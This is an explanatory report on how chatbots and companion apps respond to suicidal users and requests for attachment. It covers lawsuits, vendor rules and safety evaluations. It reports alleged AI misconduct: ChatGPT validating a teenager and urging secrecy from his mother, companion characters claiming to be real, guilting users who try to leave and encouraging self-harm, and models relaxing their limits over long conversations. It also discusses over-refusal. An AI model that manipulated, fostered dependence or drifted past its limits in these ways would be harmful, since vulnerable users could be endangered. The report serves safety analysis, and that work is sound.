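Automatic termination is simple, and it prevents the assistant from giving a worse answer in that conversation, however badly its safeguards have weakened. This makes it reasonable as a last resort when a separate check finds that the assistant's replies have become dangerous. The software could then close the conversation with a message that names a local crisis service and offers to connect the user to it.

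Ending the conversation is a poor response to a disclosure. In the earlier base-rate example, seven of every eight flagged users were not at risk, and they would all lose their conversations. In the Raine case, if every flag had ended a conversation, Adam could have been cut off more than 20 times a week by April 2025. If only flags with more than 90% confidence had done so, he would have been cut off at most 23 times over the whole period. Neither threshold would have caught the last photograph, if it did score 0%. A user can also open a new conversation within seconds and leave out whatever ended the previous one.

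The Raines cite a milder proposal, which a group of clinicians made in an open letter to OpenAI in September 2025. The clinicians recommended that whenever a user expresses suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT should immediately reply that it isn't human and can't provide the support the user needs, and refer them to a trusted person or 988. That reply is honest about what software can't do, but on its own it would be a disguised refusal, and the man would receive it just after confiding that he feels like a burden.

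Locking one subject fits his case better. After he has disclosed his distress and asked about the dose, the assistant would refuse to give information about suicide methods for the rest of the conversation, whatever reason he gave later, but would keep talking about everything else. The Raines want refusals that nobody can circumvent, which would work much like this. He loses little from the lock if he is only a careful parent. A suicidal user would lose much more if a developer locked the whole topic of suicide, because he could no longer talk about wanting to die.

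A separate classifier should check every reply for information about means of self-harm, because the main model may become less reliable over time. The lock should also carry over into new conversations, or he could remove it by starting again. It is harder to decide how long the lock should last, since one that expired at midnight wouldn't help him, but one that lasted for years would get in his way if he recovered and trained as a nurse. For a teenager, a developer could apply the lock from the start, before any signs of distress.

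An assistant that only listens would reflect back what the man writes and ask about it, but offer no solutions. OpenAI's February 2025 instruction leaned this way. According to the passage quoted in the *First Amended Complaint*, the assistant should help the user feel heard rather than focus on "fixing" the problem. This approach respects an adult who wants to talk about dying without being lectured, and it prevents some bad advice.

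Someone in danger needs more than listening. In the crisis calls that Mishara and colleagues monitored, active listening was not associated with better outcomes. An assistant that only reflects a person's feelings can also end up agreeing with them, as ChatGPT allegedly did with Adam. So even an assistant that gives no advice about the man's life should ask whether he is thinking of killing himself and urge him to get the medicine out of reach.

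In a human takeover, a trained person joins the conversation or replaces the assistant. For someone who may act tonight, this is probably the best option, since a counsellor can notice what a model misses and can request an ambulance. It works best if the assistant asks the user first, because some people choose an assistant to avoid burdening a person and might stop writing if a stranger appeared without warning.

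The main obstacle to having humans take over these conversations is the number of counsellors needed. If each of the roughly 1.35 million ChatGPT users who may show signs of suicidal planning in a week had one half-hour conversation with a counsellor, that would take 675,000 hours, or full-time work for nearly 17,000 counsellors with no time for breaks or notes. In August 2025, OpenAI was considering letting people reach a network of licensed professionals through ChatGPT, ideally before they were in acute crisis, but warned that this would take time. Until such a network exists, a product can offer human takeover only to the users in most danger, or pass people to existing crisis lines.

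A pause is the mildest option. ChatGPT already suggests a break during very long sessions, though OpenAI didn't report in its August statement whether people take one. A break could help someone who has been going over the same thoughts late at night. It may also help the assistant, because a fresh conversation doesn't contain hundreds of earlier messages. But a safety note would have to carry over, or the new conversation would begin with no record of the disclosure.

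An enforced pause, like ending the conversation, leaves a person in acute danger alone at the worst moment. The assistant should therefore ask about suicide and the means at hand before it suggests a break. For example, it would be bad advice to tell a user to get some rest when he has just written that he wants to die and the medicine is beside him.

For the man, the safest combination is probably for the assistant to keep refusing information about suicide methods and keep talking with him until somebody else can be with him, with a counsellor available if he accepts one. Once the medicine is locked away and his brother has arrived, the conversation should be able to end. The assistant can sum up what he has agreed to do, as a 988 counsellor would, and encourage him to put the phone down and talk to his brother. Someone who read "never change or quit the conversation" literally might have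 marked that as a mistake.

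## Companion apps and requests for attachment

Suppose the man's brother comes over that night, they lock the medicine away, and the man keeps writing to the assistant every evening for two months. He no longer asks about doses, but he wants the assistant to promise never to leave him and to agree that his family doesn't really care. Neither request is for information about how to harm himself, so the reason for the earlier refusal no longer applies, but granting them could still make him worse off.

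Requests for attachment are close to the purpose of a companion app, a chatbot built to act as a friend, partner or character, while a general-purpose assistant gets them among many other requests. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) describes one of the best-known companion apps, Character.AI, where people message chatbots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters or create their own.

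### What the assistant should decline

When the man asks for closeness, the assistant has to refuse to make a promise, give an opinion or go along with a pretence, rather than withhold a fact as it did when he asked about a dose. It can still give him most of the company he wants.

| Request | Problem with granting it | What the assistant can offer |
|---|---|---|
| A promise never to leave | The company can change, sell or close the product. | An honest answer about whether he can come back and what it will remember |
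| Agreement that his family doesn't care | The assistant has heard only his side, and he may stop asking them for help. | Interest in what they did that hurt him |
| Secrecy | The company stores the conversation, and its staff may read it. | A plain account of who might see what he writes |
| Romance | He may come to rely on feelings that the software can't be shown to have. | For an adult, a love story that both sides treat as a story |
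| A role it must never break | A character who stays in the story can't deal with a real emergency. | Role-play that stops if he is in danger |

Few requests for attachment call for a hard refusal. An adult who enjoys a romantic story with a character and knows it is fiction may come to no harm, and an assistant that won't discuss loneliness at all is over-refusing. The assistant should become firmer when the user treats the fiction as fact or when the fiction gives them a reason to avoid other people. Requests for secrecy are the most dangerous of these for someone at risk. For example, ChatGPT allegedly advised Adam Raine not to confide in his mother, and that advice contained no information about suicide methods.

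### Why companions tend to agree

When a model plays a persona, agreeing to a user's request looks like doing the job well. On Character.AI, a user creates a character by writing a name, a description and a definition, and the model then plays that part. If the character is a loving partner, refusing to promise to stay seems out of character, so the model can treat the refusal as a mistake. The interface can add to the effect. One lawsuit alleges that characters stammered, displayed an ellipsis as though they were typing, and in many cases insisted that they were real people.

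Memory makes the closeness more convincing. A companion that asks about a job interview the user mentioned last week seems to have been thinking about him. If it also stores its own promises, it can treat an affectionate exaggeration from March as an established fact of the relationship by May. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) names memory and personification as features that can harm young users. Memory can also protect them, which is the purpose of OpenAI's safety summaries.

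Companies also earn more when people stay. Character.AI sold a premium version for $9.99 a month. Americans for Responsible Innovation point to leaked documents showing that Meta trained chatbots to message people unprompted so that more of them would come back and keep using the product. If training favours replies that users rate highly or that prolong conversations, the model will learn to agree with users, even if the company never tells it to cling to them.

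In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied how companion apps respond when users try to leave. Roughly four in ten replies to 1,200 farewells on six popular apps used an emotional tactic, such as making users feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained the increase, not enjoyment. Time spent in a companion app is therefore a poor measure of how much it helps the user.

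### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a boy in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. Garcia (*Testimony of Megan Garcia*, 2025) told a Senate subcommittee that hers was the first US wrongful-death suit against an AI company over a suicide. She attached the court's main ruling, which sets out her allegations. The judge had to assume the allegations were true at that stage, and no court has since decided whether they are.

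Garcia alleges that her son became addicted to the app within a couple of months. He withdrew from his family and left his basketball team. His parents took him to a therapist, who didn't know about Character.AI and blamed social media. He talked mainly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, and his chats with some of them allegedly included sexual role-play. In a journal, he wrote that he couldn't go a day without one of the characters, and that he and the character both became depressed when apart.

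In one exchange, he wrote that the world was cruel and that he would keep living so that they could be together. The character then asked him to "stay loyal to me" and to ignore other women's romantic interest. His stated reason for living was a relationship with a fictional character that was also discouraging him from real relationships. A quick reader could miss this and score the exchange as protective because he had promised to live.

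In his last messages, he wrote of coming home to the character, and it asked him to come. Within the love story, "home" meant a reunion. A reader who knew about his earlier suicidal thoughts would have had reason to ask what he meant, but a character that stays in its role has no natural way to ask. Garcia testified that when he confided his suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him that it wasn't human or that he needed help from a person.

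Character.AI responded that it cared deeply about users' safety and aimed to provide an "engaging and safe" space, according to the Free Speech Center. In court, it and the other defendants relied mostly on legal arguments, which Judge Anne Conway ruled on in May 2025.

| Issue | Defendants' argument | Ruling of 21 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Free speech | The First Amendment protects users' right to receive the chatbot's words. | The company may rely on its users' rights, but the judge was "not prepared" to hold that the output is speech "at this stage". |
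| Product liability | The app is a service, so the law on defective products doesn't apply. | The app is a product so far as the claims concern defects in the app and not the ideas or expressions within it. |
| Negligence | They had no special relationship with the boy and so owed him no duty. | Garcia had sufficiently alleged a duty, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk. |
| Google's role | Google neither made nor distributed the app. | The claims against Google could go ahead. |
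| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Garcia had not stated a valid claim. | Dismissed. |

The court let most of the case continue. It did not find that the chatbot caused the boy's death or that chatbots' words never have constitutional protection.

According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, many precedents support the company's free speech argument. In its motion, the company argued that courts have consistently dismissed claims over allegedly harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. Goldman goes further in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, arguing that the judge is clearly wrong because stringing words together is speech. He also rejects the distinction between an app's defects and its expression, since he thinks nobody can describe the defects without describing what the app does.

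The line between design and expression is hard to draw when a companion app's character asks for attachment. Failing to check a child's age is plainly a design choice, but a character's plea for loyalty is expression that the company's choices about training, personas and memory made likely. A rule that covers only design could still require companies to check ages, keep reminding users that a character is software, and interrupt role-play when someone mentions suicide. None of these measures requires a court to judge a particular line of dialogue.

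Garcia's case won't resolve the question, because she reached a settlement with Character.AI, its founders and Google in January 2026, as Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The defendants also agreed to settle four other cases. Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) reported that these came from Colorado, New York and Texas, and that the court documents did not disclose the terms. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or show good cause to reopen the case. A settlement is neither an admission nor a finding of fault, so the May 2025 ruling remains an early decision by one trial judge.

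### Kentucky's complaint

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI in January 2026 under the state's consumer-protection and data-protection laws, among others. WKMS's *Kentucky AG's lawsuit says AI company 'preys' on youth* (2026) quotes his allegation that the chatbot "preys upon children's inability to distinguish between real and artificial 'friends.'" According to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*, the state also alleges that the company failed to disclose that its chatbots could assure children they were real. Coleman wants a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits from the alleged conduct.

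The consumer-protection theory suits cases about attachment better in one respect than Garcia's wrongful-death theory, which requires a parent to connect a chatbot to a particular death. A consumer-protection case can focus on whether the company misled families about what it was selling, and a court can check a chatbot's claim to be a real friend.

Previously redacted parts of the complaint became public in October 2026. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that they describe conversations in 2025 in which chatbots allegedly insulted users and encouraged self-harm and disordered eating. One user had emailed the company's help centre that March to report a hostile chatbot. The full circumstances are unclear, and the complaint does not give the users' ages, although it alleges that some were children. If the allegations are accurate, commitment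 to a role can make a character cruel as well as devoted, and in both cases the character stays in its role when the user is in trouble.

Character.AI has since restricted open-ended chat for minors and added tools for responding to self-harm and crises. Oberoi tried to reproduce the alleged behaviour and couldn't. This is mildly reassuring, but one reporter's test would easily miss a rare failure.

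### Attachment claims against OpenAI

General-purpose assistants face similar allegations. On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents plaintiffs, announced three suits against OpenAI. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT exploited users' vulnerabilities to make them dependent on it.

Of the three suits, Mariah Hill's is most directly about attachment. Hill longed to communicate with a loved one who had died, and allegedly developed psychosis over several months of manipulation by ChatGPT. Garrett Works, who allegedly also became psychotic, had wanted an authoritative source of information. The third suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. His family alleges that ChatGPT led him, without prompting, into philosophical conversations that persuaded him life was suffering. That claim is more about influence than affection, although the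 lawyers also blame a design that maximises engagement.

These accounts come from the plaintiffs' lawyers, and the announcement includes no reply from OpenAI. In the Raine case, OpenAI denied causing the death. The lawyers expect the suits to join the coordinated proceeding in San Francisco.

Hill's alleged situation raises a kind of request that a rule about dangerous information wouldn't cover, such as a grieving woman asking an assistant to write as her dead mother. An imagined letter in her mother's style could comfort her, as long as she and the assistant both treat it as imagined. If she asks whether her mother is really there, the assistant should plainly say no and respond to the grief behind the question. If she begins to follow instructions from the imitation, the assistant should stop it.

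### The promise never to leave

A companion character can't guarantee a promise to stay forever, because the company that runs it may close. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The company's *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) warned that the platform would close if nobody made a suitable bid, so any character that had made this promise could have disappeared within months.

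The lawsuits were probably only part of the cause. The company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the auction for the platform with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, and Disney won a separate $20 million licence to some of the technology. The sale isn't final. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) lists a court hearing on 7 and 8 December 2026 and an expected closing date for the deals at about the end of that month.

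The sale also matters when a user asks a character to keep a secret, because the character has no control over who will own the conversation next year. Users' chats are due to pass to the new owner so that people can keep their characters and histories. Attorneys general from 42 states objected, arguing that the buyer should have to keep Character.AI's original privacy commitments. The News International reports that there are about 21 million American accounts, more than 2 million of them belonging to minors. Character.AI says that it isn't selling data to a data buyer and that no under-18 accounts, or their data, will transfer. The account of a teenager who registered as an adult might still transfer.

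### When a companion changes or disappears

Developers can reduce attachment by making a companion less intimate or removing it, but people who already depend on it may feel a loss. Three changes since 2023 show how this happens.

In February 2023, Replika's maker removed erotic role-play from the app, shortly after Italy's data-protection regulator had acted against it. Many users complained that their partner had turned cold or become somebody else. The company restored the feature for existing users in March. *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas et al., 2024) examined posts in Replika's Reddit community from around the time of the removal and reported follow-up experiments. Users who felt that their companion's identity had changed were more likely to mourn it and to value the new version less. In further studies, Replika users reported feeling closer to their companion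 than to their best human friend.

People who post in a fan community are probably more attached than most users, so their posts can't show how common grief was. The experiments make it more likely that the change itself caused the feeling of loss. They also suggest that users can feel they have lost a companion when its manner suddenly changes, even if it is still available.

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s. It first limited them to two hours a day, then removed the feature in late November but still let them make one-time stories and videos. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reports that Meta has also barred minors from its AI chatbots. The allegations give companies strong reasons to do this. But a ban most affects the teenagers who rely most on the characters, and the Replika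 research was on adults, so it can't be used to predict how teenagers will react. Americans for Responsible Innovation warn that teenagers barred by one company may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards.

The third change affected a general-purpose assistant. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning, then restored it for paying users within days after an outcry. *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 social-media posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. Some people had built their work around the model, while others regarded it as a companion. Losing the choice of model helped turn private complaints into a collective protest about users' rights. Because the posts come from campaigners, they are better evidence of why people protested than of how users felt in general.

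OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice, and said that 0.1% of users still chose it each day. With more than 900 million weekly users, that could be about 900,000 people. The coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI also centre on GPT-4o, so some of the qualities its defenders missed may be ones that plaintiffs call defects. Both groups could be right, because a model can comfort many people and still endanger some of them.

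When a company has to withdraw a companion, users may be at risk. The company can give them weeks of notice so they have time to grieve and adjust, let them keep their conversations, and avoid having the character plead or say a dramatic farewell. It should also look for users who have disclosed suicidal thoughts and help them arrange other support before the withdrawal. A dangerous feature may have to be removed immediately, but the company can keep the rest of the conversation open.

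### Does reliance make people lonelier?

Lonely people seek out companion apps, so a survey that finds more loneliness among users can't show whether the loneliness or the app use came first. Randomised trials can give better evidence of cause, but only about whatever the researchers assigned at random.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the best-known study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They assigned 981 adults to nine groups of about 109 people, who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Each group used text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and talked about personal subjects, impersonal subjects or anything they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

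The assigned voice and subject made little consistent difference. Voice seemed to have an early advantage over text, but this faded among heavy users, and personal conversations did not produce a surge in dependence. The clearest pattern was that participants who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable than those who spent less.

This result doesn't prove that heavy use causes loneliness, even though it comes from a randomised trial, because people who were having a bad month may have talked to the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how participants would have fared without one. Average use was a little over five minutes a day, far below the hours that the lawsuits describe. The trial is good evidence that modest use in any of these forms has similar effects on most adults, but weak evidence about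 people like Sewell Setzer.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) did include a comparison group. For ten minutes a day over 21 days, 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games. On average, the companion had no significant effect on social health or relationships. However, with about 90 people per group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so the study could have missed a smaller effect. People who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and people who saw it that way reported that it influenced their relationships more. This is also a correlation, but it suggests which users to watch.

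In a third trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship more or less strongly. They studied 3,532 people, some of them for a month. Moderately relationship-seeking versions were the most appealing and produced the most attachment, perhaps because the extreme ones seemed overdone. After a month, the researchers found signs of lasting attachment but no discernible benefit to users' psychological or social health.

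This result is the most useful of the three for developers because participants were randomly assigned to models. It shows that a model's manner can cause attachment, and that users' enjoyment doesn't indicate whether the attachment is good for them. It also suggests that the problem isn't limited to lavishly affectionate chatbots, since an agreeable one that seems slightly too eager for the user's company may create more attachment.

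### Lonely users who benefit

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that a short conversation with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking with another person, and more than watching videos. Over a week, participants also felt less lonely after each conversation. Feeling heard explained much of the effect. The research measured how people felt just after a conversation, so its results are compatible with finding no benefit after a month.

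*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. Most were lonely, and 30 students reported that Replika had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The students chose to use the app and judged its effect themselves, and there was no comparison group, so nobody can tell how many would have recovered anyway. Dismissing 30 such reports would still be reckless, especially when deciding whether to switch a companion off.

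The two bodies of evidence are consistent if a companion relieves loneliness for an evening without changing its causes. That relief can be valuable to someone who is housebound or needs to get through the night, but it becomes a problem if it stops them from calling a friend or relative. The trials lasted a month at most and enrolled few people in crisis, so they can't show how often this happens to users at risk. In the meantime, developers can keep the attentive listening, which seems to help, and leave out the claims of exclusivity, which no study has found necessary.

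### "You're the only one who understands me"

One night, after a bad evening with his family, the man writes that the assistant is the only one who understands him and asks it to say so. An eager companion might reply:

> I do understand you, better than anyone. They've never seen the real you. I'll always be here.

An overcautious assistant might reply:

> I'm an AI and can't form relationships. Please consider reaching out to friends, family or a professional.

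The first reply gives him what he asked for and a reason to give up on his family. Everything in the second is defensible, but he has just confided in the assistant and it answers with a notice. A better reply would stay with him and decline the claim:

> You've written to me most nights since you lost your job, and you've told me things you haven't told anyone else. It makes sense that this feels like the one place where you're understood. But I won't say I'm the only one who understands you, because I'm an AI and I know only what you've typed here. Your brother came over when you needed him, and he hasn't heard most of this yet. He may not get it right the first time. What happened with your family tonight?

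The reply opens with details from his messages, which show attention better than a declaration of affection would. It calls his feeling understandable without agreeing that it is accurate. The refusal takes one sentence and gives a true reason, that his brother can't yet have understood something he hasn't heard.

The reply also avoids the opposite mistake of assuring him that his family loves him. The assistant doesn't know that, and for some users it would be false. If his family is cruel to him, the assistant can accept this and ask about a friend, a former colleague or a doctor. The reply also warns him that his brother may get it wrong, because one clumsy conversation could otherwise seem to prove that only the assistant understands him.

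He may answer, "So you're leaving me too." The assistant can tell him that it isn't ending the conversation. It can also say that it can't promise the app will always exist, which is a good reason for his brother to know how bad the nights get. Then it should return to what happened that evening. If his question suggests that he is thinking of suicide again, it should ask him directly.

The same reply, with some changes, works if he has asked the assistant to play a partner called Anna. Anna can be fond of him within the story, and can refuse to be jealous of his brother. She shouldn't claim to be the only person who understands him, because he may go on believing it outside the story. If he writes that he wants to die, the assistant should drop the role in one sentence, keeping the same calm tone, and ask whether he is safe. It can leave open whether to resume the story another day.

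If the user asks for the same assurance every night, the assistant can briefly decline and ask whether he has told his brother any of it yet. If he has, the assistant can ask how his brother reacted, and if they are meeting at the weekend, it can help him decide what to talk about.

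## What vendors' rules now say and how well models follow them

A developer's rules, and how well the model has learned them, determine whether a real assistant would tell the man that it isn't the only one who understands him and then ask about his evening. Developers have little common guidance. Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit that brings AI companies together with outside groups, reports wide agreement that suicide and self-harm are a key challenge for these systems, but no such agreement on how to identify suicidal thoughts or reply appropriately.

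### The written rules

OpenAI's rules for its models are in the Model Spec, to which the company added principles for users under 18 in December 2025 (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025). Anthropic's rules are in a constitution, which sets out the values the company trains Claude on; a system prompt, which adds instructions in Anthropic's own apps; and a short protocol on suicide and self-harm.

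| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Always refused | Content that encourages or enables self-harm | Content that promotes or facilitates suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm |
| Support required | Supportive replies, crisis resources, and encouragement to turn to other people | Empathy, referral to trained people, and encouragement to contact trusted ones |
| If instructions conflict | The instruction with more authority wins, and nobody can override the hard safety rules. | Claude mostly uses judgement, but some protections for users always apply. |
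| Minors | Teenagers aged 13 to 17 may use ChatGPT, with extra protections. | Users of Claude.ai must be 18 or older. |
| Emotional reliance | A safety category with its own tests | Claude may give emotional support, but should care whether the user has other support. |

Both companies would have their assistant withhold the dose from the man and keep supporting him. They differ more in how they settle conflicts.

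OpenAI gives every instruction a level of authority. Developers and users can change defaults, but they can't override hard rules. For example, models should not abuse users by default, but OpenAI expects them to comply when a user asks for a humorous roasting. So if the man told ChatGPT to drop the sympathy and be blunt, it should change its tone, but it should still refuse to give him the dose, whatever he writes.

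Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgement. The constitution it published in January 2026 has a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as help with biological weapons, and information about suicide isn't on it. Claude has to weigh most other requests. Whatever a developer instructs, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and give emergency contacts or basic safety information when a life is at risk. The first duty discourages soft refusals. A user can also ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help, but only if there are no signs that they are at risk, so the man couldn't do this.

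OpenAI's ranking makes it easier for an outsider to tell whether a reply broke a rule. Claude's judgement may work better for a message that no rule covers, but a reader of the constitution can't predict exactly what Claude will refuse.

The Model Spec also lists three general goals, the third of which is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. OpenAI doesn't want models to pursue these goals directly, but it does want models to use them to help resolve ambiguities in the rules. Messages like the man's are often ambiguous, so this goal could add to the legal incentive to reply with only a hotline number.

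On emotional reliance, OpenAI has publicly committed to optimising replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or unhelpful time spent on the site. Neither company forbids the man from writing every evening, but their rules leave it to the assistant to notice when he has stopped talking to anyone else.

### Rules for teenagers

OpenAI's principles for users aged 13 to 17 rest on four commitments:

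- The assistant puts a teenager's safety first, even if this conflicts with other goals.
- It encourages offline relationships and trusted sources of help.
- It treats teenagers as teenagers, without condescending to them or treating them as adults.
- It is open about what they can expect.

OpenAI asks ChatGPT to take extra care with self-harm, romantic role-play, dangerous substances, eating disorders and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. If a teenager is in imminent danger, ChatGPT should urge them to contact emergency services or a crisis line.

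The first commitment settles in advance a conflict that the rules for adults leave more open. An adult has some claim to read about a risky subject without giving a reason, but when a 15-year-old asks, ChatGPT should give more weight to what could go wrong. The item about secrets addresses the kind of secrecy that ChatGPT allegedly encouraged in the Raine case.

The commitments are less helpful when they conflict. A teenager who has just confided in ChatGPT may find "talk to your parents" condescending, and it is bad advice for those whose parents are the problem. The American Psychological Association, which reviewed an early draft, wants trusted adults to supervise young people's use of AI and discuss it with them, a recommendation that assumes every teenager has such an adult.

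Anthropic avoids writing separate rules for teenagers by excluding them from Claude.ai. Users must state that they are adults when they sign up. If someone later mentions being under 18, a classifier flags the conversation for review, and Anthropic disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. This rule covers only Anthropic's own product, and other companies can build Claude into services for children if they add safeguards.

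Meta and Character.AI have also moved towards excluding minors. In August 2025, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with teenagers and to direct them to expert resources instead. The refusal covered the whole topic, so a teenager who wanted to talk about wanting to die would have been sent elsewhere. Meta later barred minors from its AI chatbots, and Character.AI ended open-ended chat for them. Google's guidelines for the Gemini app rule out instructions for suicide and self-harm, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules do.

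A ban protects a teenager only if the company knows they are a teenager. Otherwise, they use a product with no protections designed for their age.

### Why models depart from the rules

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. The document usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of the company's current models. Training can also accidentally teach a model something that conflicts with the rules, and no training covers every situation users will create.

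A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reason. Suppose a model learned to offer support only when the word "suicide" appears. Its trainers would see good replies to most of their examples, but the model would fail the man, who never uses the word.

In March 2026, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals to look for such gaps. This set of tests is meant to cover as many of the document's statements as possible, with a few examples each. OpenAI's newer models score higher on these tests than its older ones, but partly because it judged the older models against rules it wrote after releasing them. A few examples per statement also can't show how a model handles the many ways people hint at suicide.

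### Testing for both failures

Developers need to test the same model for dangerous answers and for over-refusal, since a model that refused everything would pass the first test.

Anthropic tests Claude models with two sets of single messages in seven languages. One set contains requests that may pose a risk, and Anthropic counts the replies that don't facilitate harm. The other contains harmless requests on the same subject, and it counts the refusals. A third test uses whole conversations. Anthropic's policy experts describe a user's character, aims and tactics, another Claude model plays that user, and a grader checks whether the tested model behaved appropriately throughout.

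Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, gives these results for suicide and self-harm:

| Test | Model without a system prompt | Model in Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Risky single messages: reply did not facilitate harm | 99.3% | 100% |
| Harmless single messages: model refused | 0% | 0.45% |
| Whole conversations: appropriate throughout | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |

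The Claude.ai column shows results for the same model with a nearly final version of the app's system prompt. The prompt raised the conversation score by 34 points, while refusals of harmless messages rose from none to about one in 220. The gain seems worth the added refusals, and the result fits the gap Cantor and colleagues found between apps and bare models.

The wide margins suggest that the conversation test was small. If they are 95% confidence intervals and the conversations were independent, Anthropic tested about 50 conversations in each setting. At that size, 94% means about three failures. Claude Fable 5, the previous version, scored 100% in Claude.ai, but a model that fails 6% of the time would still pass 50 conversations in a row about one time in twenty. These scores don't show that either version is better.

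Anthropic's policy experts also read the conversations and found that the new model asked users directly about suicidal thoughts more often than its predecessor, Claude Mythos 5. The new model also did not promise that calling a crisis line would never lead to contact with emergency services, a promise that would be false for 988.

The experts found one notable weakness in replies that discouraged self-harm and recommended human support. The model sometimes acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief, which could validate it as a way to cope. It also sometimes agreed with users' fears about seeking help and made their bad experiences with crisis services sound slightly worse.

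Before the launch, Anthropic changed the system prompt so that Claude would avoid describing self-harm as effective, even when the user does. Anthropic reports that the change only partly fixed the problem. If a user objects that the assistant is denying their experience, it can take their account seriously and ask what was happening before the urge began without confirming that self-harm works.

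The model was weaker on eating disorders and drugs. For eating disorders, 95.7% of its replies to risky single messages were harmless without a system prompt and 99.4% in Claude.ai, and it refused none of the harmless requests in either setting. On drugs, it tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical details. In one test, it declined to give a dose but explained in detail how to take the drug more safely. Anthropic's graders flagged such replies even when the replies discouraged drug use, a stricter standard than many harm-reduction services would apply.

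Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported mental health results similar to those of Claude Opus 5. That earlier model had scored 69% on whole conversations without a system prompt and 90% in Claude.ai.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol both at responding safely to unsafe requests and at avoiding needless refusals. OpenAI drew the tests from real use and from people trying to make the model misbehave, and found gains even where the danger came from the context rather than an explicit request. The man's question about the medicine is that kind of request. The overview describes harmful requests in general, so the gain on requests involving suicide could be larger or smaller. OpenAI also found that the model applied its limits for under-18s more consistently.

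### Why scores fall over a whole conversation

Fable 5.1 handled 99.3% of risky single messages safely without a system prompt but only 60% of conversations. A conversation gives the model more chances to fail, but this explains only part of the gap. If each reply had an independent 99.3% chance of being safe, a ten-reply conversation would be safe throughout 93% of the time (0.993¹⁰ ≈ 0.93), and the figure would fall to 60% only after more than 70 replies. Each reply's chance of being safe would have to drop to about 95% for a ten-reply conversation to score 60%.

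The conversations are also harder because the simulated user has an aim and tactics, and can reveal the purpose of a request gradually. Anthropic's reviewers found that, across several subjects, the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user intended, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. The man might get help with a harmless question about his medicines, then ask a series of others, each slightly riskier than the last.

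Anthropic also judges conversations by a higher standard than single replies. A single reply to a risky message passes if it doesn't facilitate harm, so a cold refusal would pass. In a conversation, Anthropic also checks whether Claude asks clarifying questions, offers resources without being overbearing, and avoids refusing too much or revealing too much. A model could therefore fail without revealing any dangerous details, so the 40% of conversations that Fable 5.1 failed isn't necessarily the share in which it gave out means information.

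### Progress and setbacks since 2025

In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of clearly risky single messages and refused 0.075% of harmless ones. In whole conversations, it scored 86%, compared with 56% for the older Opus 4.1. Anthropic ran all these tests without a system prompt.

The summer 2026 models score between 54% and 69% on whole conversations in the same setting, which looks like a large step back. Anthropic updates its tests between releases, so some of the fall may come from harder conversations or stricter grading. But Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had regressed in how it responded to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. The company largely dealt with this by changing the Claude.ai system prompt, and planned to address the cause when training later models.

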